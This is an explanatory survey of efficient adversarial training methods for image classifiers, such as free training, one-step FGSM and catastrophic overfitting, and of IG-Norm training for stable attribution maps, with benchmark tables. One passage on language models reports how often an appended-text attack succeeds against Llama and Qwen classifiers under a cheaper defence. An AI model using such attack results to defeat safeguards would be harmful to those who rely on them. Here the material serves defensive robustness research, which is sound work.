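The backward pass used to update the weights already computes most of what an attack step needs. It carries the gradient from the loss back through every layer, and carrying it one layer further gives the gradient for the input. Shafahi and colleagues use the same backward pass both to update the weights and to move the perturbation by one step. Each update then takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as in ordinary training, which is why they call the method free.

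An image gets only one attack step each time the network sees it, so free training uses the same batch m times in a row. The perturbation builds up over these m steps while the network's weights also change. To keep the total number of updates the same, free training divides the number of epochs (complete runs through the training data) by m. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25. Each new batch starts from the perturbation that the previous batch ended with, although the images are different.

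On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly more than the 45.8% from 7-step training. With m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.9%, but raising m from 2 to 10 cut clean accuracy from 91.5% to 83.9%.

Free training compared less well on ImageNet. With perturbations of up to 4/255, a ResNet-50 was 31.8% accurate under attack after free training and 36.3% accurate after training with 2 PGD steps, which took 3.46 times as long. The 2-step network was also more accurate on clean images. Free training of a larger network, ResNet-152, reached 36.0% under attack, and by Shafahi and colleagues' timings it still took about 30% less time than 2-step training of the ResNet-50. The method remains in use. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used it in *Defense That Attacks* to train robust versions of 36 image architectures.

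### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, saw little reason why a perturbation made for one batch should suit the next. They suspected that free training worked because its attacks started away from the clean image. Their method, fast adversarial training, shifts every pixel by a random amount within the budget, takes one gradient-sign step, clips the result and trains on it. This takes 4 passes per update, twice as many as ordinary training.

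The starting point and the step size were both critical. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, one-step training from the clean image gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD. A random start raised that to 44.0%, and increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.1%. With a step size of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

Because a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is, Wong and colleagues also tested small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which determines whether any perturbation within the budget can succeed. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe after one-step training and 96.7% after 40-step training.

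Their headline result was a CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD after 6 minutes of training, when the code of Mądry and colleagues needed about 83 hours on the same hardware. Most of that gain had nothing to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues also used a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which lets training finish in far fewer epochs. They gave the older methods the same improvements and measured how long each took to reach 45%:

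| Method | Passes per update | Seconds per epoch | Epochs needed | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-step PGD | 16 | 104.9 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free, m = 8 | 2 | 13.1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| One step, random start | 4 | 25.4 | 15 | 6.3 |

The time per epoch is almost exactly proportional to the number of passes. But free training needed eight times as many epochs as PGD training, which cancelled its speed advantage per epoch. Training time fell from 83 hours to 6 minutes, a roughly 780-fold reduction. A factor of about 280 came from changes that sped up PGD training just as much, and only 2.8 came from taking a single attack step.

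The 45% target also favours one-step training. When Wong and colleagues trained for longer, 7-step PGD reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while one-step training reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The scores of 0.00% come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. One-step training works at first, but then the network loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within a single epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded this on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone monitoring only that attack would have thought the network had improved.

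FGSM perturbs a clean image in one full-size step, so training on FGSM examples lowers the loss only where that step ends. The network can learn a loss that is low there but high between the clean image and the FGSM example. FGSM then fails because it steps past the high-loss region, while PGD takes shorter steps and finds where the loss peaks.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed CIFAR-10 network with FGSM at different budgets. The network classified 38.2% of images correctly when each pixel moved by 3/255, and 91.3% when each moved by 5/255. The larger perturbation did far less damage along the same direction, so the loss must rise and then fall. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has become fitted to particular perturbation sizes.

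Wong and colleagues thought that a random start helps because it gives the network more varied perturbations, spread through the whole allowed box instead of only at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the perturbations from 10-step PGD training onto the corners. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so training with a multi-step attack works as well without the variety.

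Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. Part of the step often cancels the random shift, and clipping removes more. With a budget of ε and a step of α, the typical perturbation length for an image with d colour values is

$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation with a random start has an average length of about 7/255 times √d, whereas FGSM always gives 8/255 times √d. The gradient is a more accurate guide to the loss over a shorter step. If the random start helps only by shortening the step, an FGSM step of 7/255 with no randomness should work equally well, and it did, with 45.4% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full-length FGSM step. All three runs used early stopping.

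The random start only raises the perturbation budget at which FGSM training fails. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 without the random start and 9/255 with it. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was zero even with the random start.

One safeguard that takes little compute is to run a 5-step PGD attack on one training batch after every epoch and stop training when accuracy under the attack drops. Wong and colleagues used this to get 38.9% robust accuracy from FGSM training that would otherwise have ended at zero. But stopping early left the network undertrained, with 71.1% clean accuracy instead of about 85%.

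### Keeping the gradients aligned

FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measure how far a network is from this ideal by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η nearby:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\right)\right]$$

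Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It collapses when accuracy under PGD does. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss when alignment is low. It prevented catastrophic overfitting at every budget tested, up to 16/255, and brought one-step training close to 10-step PGD.

The penalty is built from gradients, so training needs double backpropagation, which also makes IG-Norm slow to train. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) later reported that GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 33 for plain FGSM training and 117 for multi-step PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, GradAlign took 599 minutes and PGD took 476. GradAlign was meant to avoid PGD's long training time, but on this dataset it was both slower and less robust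 than PGD.

### Which savings survive AutoAttack?

Most claims for fast methods come from papers that used different networks, schedules and attacks. In April 2026, Pan and Yao compared more than twenty methods under the same conditions. They trained 18-layer residual networks for 100 epochs without generated images, and repeated every run with three random seeds. They recorded training time and peak GPU memory, and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack.

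Several of the methods are newer ways to make one-step training safe:

- N-FGSM draws its random start from a wider range than the budget and adjusts the step to match.
- FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved from earlier attacks.
- NuAT penalises changes in the network's output around each image.
- LIET removes label information during training.

| Method | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet: minutes | Tiny-ImageNet: memory | Tiny-ImageNet: AutoAttack |
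|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD, averaged weights | 117 | 50.5% | 476 | 4.6 GB | 19.8% |
| Free | 33 | 44.3% | 138 | 4.6 GB | 13.5% |
| One step, random start | 32 | 43.1% | 135 | 4.6 GB | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.8% | 136 | 4.6 GB | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 48.0% | 599 | 6.8 GB | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 49 | 50.1% | 255 | 6.6 GB | 10.2% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 49.9% | 187 | 18.6 GB | 19.6% |
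| LIET | 43 | 50.0% | 191 | 4.6 GB | 19.9% |

The two original time-saving methods, free training and one-step training from a random start, cut training time by more than 70% but lost 6 to 7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. LIET and FGSM-PGI kept nearly all the robustness and saved about 60% of the time. N-FGSM is the fastest method that comes close to preserving robustness, losing 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and one point on Tiny-ImageNet.

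The fast methods all averaged the network's weights over the course of training, so the fair comparison is with a PGD network that also used averaging. Pan and Yao also trained a PGD network without it, but that network scored only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, which makes even free training look as good as PGD. Averaging added 6 points to the PGD network's score and about one minute to its training time.

LIET is also connected to the benchmark through Pan and Yao, who helped invent the method. But FGSM-PGI comes from a different group and has nearly the same robustness and speed, so LIET is not the only evidence for the saving. FGSM-PGI's drawback is that it needs more memory to store information from earlier attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it needed four times as much memory as PGD.

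The comparison would have come out differently under a weaker attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET beat the averaged PGD network by 1.8 points under 50-step PGD but trailed it by half a point under AutoAttack. Another method, SSAT, scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack, so reporting only the PGD result would have overstated its robustness by 13 points.

Some methods also fail unpredictably. ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points over three runs. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce those figures. NuAT was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10, but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD training reached 26.9%. Users of such methods need to test the finished network with a strong attack, and may have to retrain it.

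Pan and Yao exclude generated images, which makes the comparison fair but limits how far the results apply. The best CIFAR-10 networks exceed 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, using much larger architectures and millions of generated images. It is not known whether one-step training would save as much computation for those networks without losing robustness.

### The hidden cost of tuning

Teymourian and colleagues argue that many fast methods require a lot of hidden tuning. A method may avoid catastrophic overfitting on CIFAR-10 only because its inventors found settings that work on that dataset. A new dataset requires new settings, and each attempt to find them takes another training run. These runs quickly use up the time saved. In the benchmark, three runs of LIET on CIFAR-10 take 130 minutes, which is longer than one run of PGD.

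To test how well settings carry over between datasets, several methods were trained on PathMNIST, a set of small images of tissue samples, using the settings from their original papers. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, N-FGSM and another recent method, AAER, each reached only 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM reached 15.5% and AAER 17.2%.

Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under 10-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1% on PathMNIST but lowered it from 48.7% to 39.8% on CIFAR-10, so no single setting suited both datasets. The 37.1% may also be far too high an estimate of robustness, because the network trained with the original step size scored 18.8% under PGD but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. GradAlign reached at most 8.7% under PGD on PathMNIST across the five penalty strengths tested.

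Their own method, SORA, adjusts the step size during training. It takes the gradient g at the random starting point, as any one-step method does. It then borrows the trick behind free training and extends the backward pass that updates the weights to the input, which gives the gradient g′ at the perturbed image for almost nothing. The two gradients determine the step size for the next batch:

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sgn}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\;\frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\right)$$

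If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, so v is 1 and SORA uses the maximum step, 16/255. If instead g = (3, −1) and g′ = (2, 1), then v = (2 − 1)/4 = 0.25, and with α₀ = 0.02 the step shrinks to about 7/255. In practice, SORA uses a moving average of v over many batches and gives each colour value its own random step between zero and α*.

With the same settings on every dataset, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 18.6% on ImageNet-100, with higher clean accuracy than its rivals on both. On CIFAR-10, it used the maximum step almost throughout and offered no gain in robustness. Its accuracy under 10-step PGD was 48.6%, compared with 48.7% for N-FGSM.

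Most of the method's robustness comes from the adaptive step. Removing it cut accuracy under PGD on PathMNIST from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between colour values cut it only to 45.4%. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's view that the length of the step matters more than the variety of perturbations.

SORA also has settings to choose. Teymourian and colleagues found that α₀ hardly affected results on CIFAR-10 but clearly affected them on PathMNIST. One set of values worked on all six datasets they tested, which is broader evidence than most fast methods have, but those values may not work on other datasets. The cosine between g and g′, which SORA computes anyway, began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged, so any one-step method could use it as an early warning.

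### Attacking only some of the images

Attacking fewer images can also reduce the number of passes. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, run 10-step PGD on only a quarter of each batch. They favour images with a small margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score of any other class. The network trains on the attacked quarter and the whole clean batch.

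The attack then takes the equivalent of 5 full-batch passes instead of 20. The clean update adds 2 and the update on the attacked images adds 0.5, for a total of 7.5, compared with 22 for full PGD training. Training should therefore be almost three times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it took 199 minutes instead of 256, which is 1.3 times as fast, though Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly a twofold reduction.

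The choice of images affected robustness. Under 40-step PGD, the network trained on small-margin images scored 40.3%, while one trained on randomly chosen images scored 30.2%. Full PGD training scored 38.0%, so selecting small-margin images appeared to improve robustness as well as speed.

There are good reasons to doubt that result. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but give no AutoAttack scores. Their undefended network kept 11.6% accuracy under PGD, while the undefended CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues kept none, which suggests that Ye and colleagues used an unusually weak attack. Their full PGD baseline was also weak. Wong and colleagues, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion, both got more than 50% accuracy under attack from PGD training of a similar 18-layer network. Until someone repeats the comparison with AutoAttack and a stronger baseline, the method offers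 a modest saving and unproven robustness.

### Language models

Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation when the network is a language model. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They started from latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's internal activations because words can't change by small amounts. An 8-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of its computation. Their method freezes the model and trains only a small correction to its activations, with at most 0.02% as many weights as the model. It also computes the attacks on a copy of the model with a quarter of the feed-forward neurons removed. Compared with full latent adversarial training, this cut computation per step by 29.6% on average, peak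 memory by 57% to 74%, and time per step by 13% to 32%. However, the models were clearly less robust. On film reviews, a strong attack that appends optimised text succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 15% of the time, up from 2% with full training, and against the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B 26% of the time, up from 10%. Without any defence, it succeeded at least 97% of the time against both models. In tests on a third model, removing half of the neurons instead of a quarter raised the attack's success rate from 33% to 89%.

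## How does IG-Norm train a model to give stable explanations?

IG-Norm keeps the ordinary loss on each clean image and adds a penalty on the attributions that an attacker could create by perturbing it. With λ for the weight of the penalty, Chen and colleagues minimise

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right\|_1\right]$$

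The superscript L means that IG explains the loss here, along the path from the clean image x to its perturbed neighbour x′. Each attribution is one pixel's share of the change in loss, and the 1-norm sums the absolute values of these shares.

A second version, IG-Sum-Norm, computes the loss on the perturbed image, as adversarial training does, and adds the same penalty with weight β:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left\{L(\theta,x',y)+\beta\left\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right\|_1\right\}\right]$$

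With β = 0, this is Mądry and colleagues' objective.

### Why explain the loss, and why between neighbours?

The map that a doctor looks at normally explains the score of the predicted class, starting from a fixed baseline $u$. The direct way to stabilise this map would be to penalise how much it changes when the image $x$ is perturbed to $x'$, which is $\|\mathrm{IG}(u,x')-\mathrm{IG}(u,x)\|_1$. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, start from this penalty and change it in two ways. They explain the loss instead of the model's output, which makes little difference in a one-layer model because both depend on the same weighted sum of the features. They also replace the difference between the two maps with the IG between the two images, because they consider the two quantities intuitively similar.

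*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same formula by using the clean image as the baseline. The clean image's attributions are then all zero, so the change in the attribution map is IG(x, x′).

For a linear function the replacement is exact, but for a curved one it can miss a change completely. For example, F = min(1, x₁ + x₂) rises until the features add up to 1 and is flat after that. F equals 1 at x = (1, 1), at x′ = (1.1, 0.9) and everywhere between them, so the IG between them is zero and IG-Norm adds no penalty. But the attributions measured from a baseline of (0, 0) change from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45), so a penalty of zero doesn't guarantee a stable map. The case for the penalty is mostly empirical. On all four of Chen and colleagues' datasets, it made the maps harder to scramble than those of undefended networks.

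### One update, step by step

Each update has an attack step, which looks for a damaging perturbation, and a gradient step, which changes the weights. For IG-Norm they work like this:

1. Start from a random point x′ within the budget around the clean image.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Compute the attributions between x and x′ with m path segments, add up their absolute values, and differentiate the total with respect to x′. Take one PGD step that increases the total, and repeat.
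3. Hold the final x′ fixed. Compute the attributions again with a larger m, add λ times their total to the clean loss, and update the weights to reduce the result.

IG-Sum-Norm uses L(x′) plus β times the total in both steps. The random start is important because every attribution is zero at x′ = x, where the absolute value has a kink, so the attack has no direction to follow.

Chen and colleagues took 40 PGD steps on MNIST, 20 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the MNIST format), and 7 on the two colour datasets, one of German traffic signs (GTSRB) and one of flowers. The attack step used 10 segments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5 on the colour images, while the gradient step used 50 on every dataset. They used fewer segments in the attack step because it takes most of the training time.

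Five or ten segments may be enough for a path between neighbours, because the path is short and the gradient usually changes little along it. An ordinary attribution map needs more segments because its path starts at a distant baseline. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, needed about 128 segments to match the result with 300. The risk of using too few is that the x′ with the largest approximate total isn't the one with the largest exact total. As in adversarial training, an update on the wrong perturbation can leave the worst case as bad as before.

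The weights λ and β also needed tuning. If they were too large, training failed to converge, and if they were too small, the attributions stayed fragile. Chen and colleagues tried 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and kept whichever gave the most stable attributions. For IG-Norm, they chose λ = 1 on every dataset except the flower dataset, where they chose 0.1.

### Two older methods as special cases

IG-Norm belongs to a family of objectives in which any function s can measure the size of the attributions:

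$$L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}\,s\left(\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right)$$

If s is a plain sum that keeps the signs, and λ = 1, the objective becomes adversarial training. By completeness, the attributions add up to the change in loss, so

$$L(x)+\max_{x'}\sum_i\mathrm{IG}^{L}_i(x,x')=L(x)+\max_{x'}\left[L(x')-L(x)\right]=\max_{x'}L(x')$$

The clean loss cancels, leaving Mądry and colleagues' inner maximum. The proof works for any path from x to x′. It also works for attributions to hidden-layer neurons instead of pixels, because completeness holds there too, as Chen and colleagues show. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) uses completeness in the same way to connect a different attribution penalty to adversarial training.

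The other special case keeps the 1-norm but approximates IG with a single segment. Chen and colleagues take the gradient at the start of each segment, so the only gradient left is the one at the clean image:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{L}_i(x,x')\approx(x'_i-x_i)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

No pixel can move by more than ε, so the absolute value of its attribution is at most ε times the absolute value of its gradient. An attacker reaches this limit by moving every pixel by ε, in either direction. The objective becomes

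$$L(x)+\lambda\varepsilon\left\|\nabla_x L(x)\right\|_1$$

This is an ordinary penalty on the input gradient, and training with it needs no attack because a formula gives the maximum. If the budget limits the perturbation's 2-norm instead, squaring the penalty gives the squared 2-norm of the gradient. Chen and colleagues trace that kind of penalty to Drucker and LeCun's 1992 paper on double backpropagation.

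Chen and colleagues also wrote a version that limits the average size of the perturbations over the whole dataset. They proved that a relaxed form of it splits into a separate search for each image, with a penalty for distance from the original image instead of a hard limit. They ran no experiments with this form because it is so close to the original objective, and a NeurIPS reviewer called that part of the paper gratuitous.

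### Why the norm is stricter than the sum

Suppose a perturbation adds 0.50 to the loss through one pixel and removes 0.48 through another. The loss rises by only 0.02, so the perturbation hardly affects the objective of adversarial training. But IG-Norm penalises the 1-norm of the two contributions, which is 0.98.

The gap between the two measures is always twice the total size of the negative attributions. Call that total N, which is 0.48 here, so that 0.98 = 0.02 + 2 × 0.48. Because the sum equals the change in loss,

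$$L(x)+\left\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right\|_1=L(x')+2N$$

With λ = 1, IG-Norm therefore minimises the highest value of L(x′) + 2N that a perturbation can produce, while adversarial training minimises the highest value of L(x′). N is never negative, so the IG-Norm objective is an upper bound on the adversarial training objective.

Chen and colleagues also describe an objective that lies between the two, in which the penalty is the largest change in the loss, up or down:

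$$\max_{x'}L(x')\;\le\;L(x)+\max_{x'}\left|L(x')-L(x)\right|\;\le\;L(x)+\max_{x'}\left\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right\|_1$$

It exceeds the worst-case loss only when some perturbation lowers the loss by more than any other raises it.

The bound weakens when λ is below 1. The IG-Norm objective is then at least

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(x)+\lambda\max_{x'}L(x')$$

On the flower photographs, where λ was 0.1, this expression gives the worst-case loss a weight of only 10% and the clean loss 90%. IG-Sum-Norm avoids this weakness because it includes L(x′) in full and its objective is an upper bound for any β. Both bounds require exact attributions and the true maximum over x′. In practice, the segments approximate the attributions and the attack approximates the maximum, so the bounds hold only as well as those approximations.

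### When the two objectives are the same

In a one-layer model, IG-Norm with λ = 1 and adversarial training turn out to be the same method. Such a model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. For labels y = +1 and y = −1, the logistic loss is

$$L=\ln\left(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}\right)$$

where ⟨w, x⟩ is the score. Take w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and a budget of 0.1. The score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.201. If each feature moves by the full 0.1, there are four possible perturbations:

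| Perturbed input | Loss | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.263 | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.062 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.220 | 0.038 | −0.019 | 0.057 |
| (1.1, 0.6) | 0.184 | −0.035 | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| (1.1, 0.4) | 0.153 | −0.032 | −0.016 | 0.048 |

The input (0.9, 0.6) gives both the highest loss and the largest norm. The first feature's weight is twice the size of the second's, so the 0.062 rise in loss splits between them 2:1. Both attributions are positive, so their sum equals their norm, and adding either to the clean loss gives 0.263. At (0.9, 0.4) and (1.1, 0.6) the attributions partly cancel, but their norms are smaller and so don't affect the maximum.

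Chen and colleagues prove this for every one-layer model whose loss is convex and never falls as the score moves away from the correct label. Chalasani and colleagues, a team with three of the same members, give the same proof. It starts from a formula for IG in a one-layer model, in which Δ is the perturbation x′ − x:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{L}_i(x,x')=\left[L(x')-L(x)\right]\frac{w_i\Delta_i}{\langle w,\Delta\rangle}$$

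Each feature's share of the change in loss is its share of the change in score. Taking absolute values and adding them up gives

$$\left\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\right\|_1=\frac{\left|L(x')-L(x)\right|}{\left|\langle w,\Delta\rangle\right|}\;\sum_i|w_i\Delta_i|$$

The fraction is the average slope of the loss along the path. The sum is largest when every feature moves by the full budget, which gives ε‖w‖₁, or 0.3 in the example. All four perturbations in the table reach 0.3, so their norms differ only because of the slope. A convex loss gets steeper as it rises, so the slope is greatest when every feature's change raises the loss, and then no attribution is negative. Both objectives then equal the loss with the score lowered by ε‖w‖₁, here from 1.5 to 1.2. Chen and colleagues identify this with soft-margin training, a classic method that trains a classifier to get each example right by a margin.

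In the same example, a crude approximation with one segment would give a penalty of 0.055 instead of 0.062, because it uses only the slope at the clean input even though the loss steepens towards the perturbed input.

For logistic regression, then, a separate attribution penalty adds nothing to adversarial training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies one-layer models and their ordinary saliency maps, which start from a fixed baseline. It finds that the maps' stability depends mainly on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights. Adversarial training affects the weights directly, since the term ε‖w‖₁ penalises large ones.

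In a deeper network, a pixel has no single fixed weight. The sign of its gradient can change along the path, and changing the pixel can raise the loss when combined with changes to some pixels and lower it when combined with changes to others. The perturbation with the highest loss can then include negative attributions, so the objectives are no longer equivalent.

IG-Sum-Norm might protect predictions better than IG-Norm because its attack step maximises a quantity that includes the loss. In the table, the losses range from 0.153 to 0.263, but the norms only from 0.048 to 0.062. If the loss were exactly linear, all four norms would be equal, and IG-Norm's attack step would not favour the perturbation with the highest loss. In Chen and colleagues' tests, networks trained with IG-Sum-Norm kept more accuracy under attack on all four datasets than those trained with IG-Norm.

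### A small change can still reorder the pixels

IG-Norm limits how much attribution a perturbation can create, whereas top-k intersection and Kendall's tau measure whether pixels keep their ranking. Another reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper thought rank correlation was "bound to improve" under such a constraint, and asked them to acknowledge that the method fixes only a kind of brittleness they could measure.

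The link between 1-norm distance and Kendall's tau is looser than the reviewer assumed. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, compared three perturbed maps, each at a 1-norm distance of 0.7 from the original, and found very different values of tau. For example, suppose three pixels have attributions of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Shrinking all three by a fifth gives 0.32, 0.28 and 0.20. The total change is 0.20, but the order stays the same, so tau is 1. Moving 0.10 from the first pixel to the second instead gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The total change is again 0.20, but the top two pixels swap places and tau falls to 0.33.

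This would matter less if training made the attributions almost constant, because only pixels with nearly equal attributions could then swap ranks. In practice, the penalty is still large at the end of training.

### Why the penalty stays high

When training on MNIST stopped, the clean loss was about 1 and the penalty was between 10 and 20. With λ = 1, the penalty made up more than 90% of the objective, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the optimisation had not been very effective. They reported that the final penalty was typically in the tens to hundreds across their experiments.

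The MNIST figures are more plausible as totals for a batch of 50 images than as values for a single image, which is how the paper presents them. As batch totals, they would give a clean loss of 0.02 per image, which fits a network with 98.7% clean accuracy, and a penalty of 0.2 to 0.4, still 10 to 20 times the loss. As single-image values, they would mean that the trained network did worse on the training objective than one that ignores its input and gives every digit a probability of 0.1. Such a network has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no attributions to penalise, so its objective would be 2.3, compared with 11 to 21 for the trained network.

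Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The second derivatives needed in both steps of each update may be numerically unstable, or the architecture itself may be unsuited to stable attributions. They name depth as the main problem because gradient descent became very unstable as they added layers. This fits the first explanation better but doesn't rule out the second. A third reviewer of their paper asked whether "architecture" meant neural networks in general or only the ones they tested, and the published paper doesn't settle this.

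Ivankay and colleagues, who train with a related penalty, also describe second-order gradients as highly irregular and hard to optimise. In the attack step they replace only ReLU's second derivatives with those of softplus, which makes the sharpness of the softplus curve another setting to choose. At extreme sharpness values, the second derivatives vanish and the attack no longer finds perturbations that do much damage.

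### Results that jump around with m

Chen and colleagues also tested how the number of segments in the gradient step affects IG-Norm. They trained MNIST networks with m from 10 to 100, keeping λ at 1 and the attack step at 10 segments:

| m in the gradient step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top-100 pixels kept | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.54% | 78.05% | 67.14% | 0.257 |
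| 20 | 98.72% | 80.29% | 70.78% | 0.270 |
| 30 | 98.70% | 80.44% | 71.06% | 0.264 |
| 40 | 98.79% | 73.41% | 64.76% | 0.273 |
| 50 | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| 60 | 98.78% | 89.25% | 63.55% | 0.223 |
| 70 | 98.80% | 74.78% | 67.37% | 0.256 |
| 80 | 98.75% | 80.26% | 69.90% | 0.263 |
| 90 | 98.61% | 78.54% | 70.88% | 0.279 |
| 100 | 98.59% | 89.36% | 59.70% | 0.221 |

Clean accuracy barely changes as m grows, but the other columns fluctuate up to the largest m. They should settle, because more segments approximate the integral more closely. The settings with the highest accuracy under attack, 60 and 100, have the least stable explanations by both measures. These two results seem to come from training runs that reached a different kind of solution rather than from a better approximation.

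Chance may explain much of the variation, since the table gives one result per setting and no measure of spread. The attribution attack's results also varied between runs on a GPU, so Chen and colleagues ran it three times on each image and kept the lowest rank correlation. Starting weights alone can also make a large difference. Ivankay and colleagues later adversarially trained MNIST networks from seven initialisations and attacked their gradient maps. Clean accuracy varied by only 0.3 points, but the share of top pixels that survived the attack ranged from 11% to 40%.

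Chen and colleagues chose m = 50 because it gave the most stable attributions, and they used that same result as their main MNIST result for IG-Norm. It probably overstates what the method usually achieves, because it is the best of ten noisy results. With m = 100, the network kept 59.7% of its top pixels, less than the 62.6% that their adversarially trained network kept without any attribution penalty.

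## Does stabilising explanations also protect predictions?

In theory, IG-Norm should protect predictions as well as explanations, because with λ = 1 its objective is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Two teams tested this in 2019 and 2020 and got opposite results.

### The first comparison

Chen and colleagues trained four networks on each of four datasets. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and 8/255 on the traffic signs and flowers. They attacked predictions with PGD, using 100 steps on the two greyscale datasets and 40 on the two colour ones. They attacked explanations with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues.

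| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Top pixels kept | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.17% | 0.00% | 46.61% | 0.176 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% | 92.47% | 62.56% | 0.242 |
| MNIST | IG-Norm | 98.74% | 81.43% | 71.36% | 0.284 |
| MNIST | IG-Sum-Norm | 98.34% | 88.17% | 72.45% | 0.311 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 90.86% | 0.01% | 39.01% | 0.461 |
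| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 85.73% | 73.01% | 46.12% | 0.625 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-Norm | 85.13% | 65.95% | 59.22% | 0.617 |
| Fashion-MNIST | IG-Sum-Norm | 85.44% | 70.26% | 72.08% | 0.675 |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 98.57% | 21.05% | 54.16% | 0.679 |
| Traffic signs | Adversarial | 97.59% | 83.24% | 68.85% | 0.752 |
| Traffic signs | IG-Norm | 97.02% | 75.24% | 74.81% | 0.756 |
| Traffic signs | IG-Sum-Norm | 95.68% | 77.12% | 74.04% | 0.768 |
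| Flowers | Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.498 |
| Flowers | Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.778 |
| Flowers | IG-Norm | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.759 |
| Flowers | IG-Sum-Norm | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.797 |

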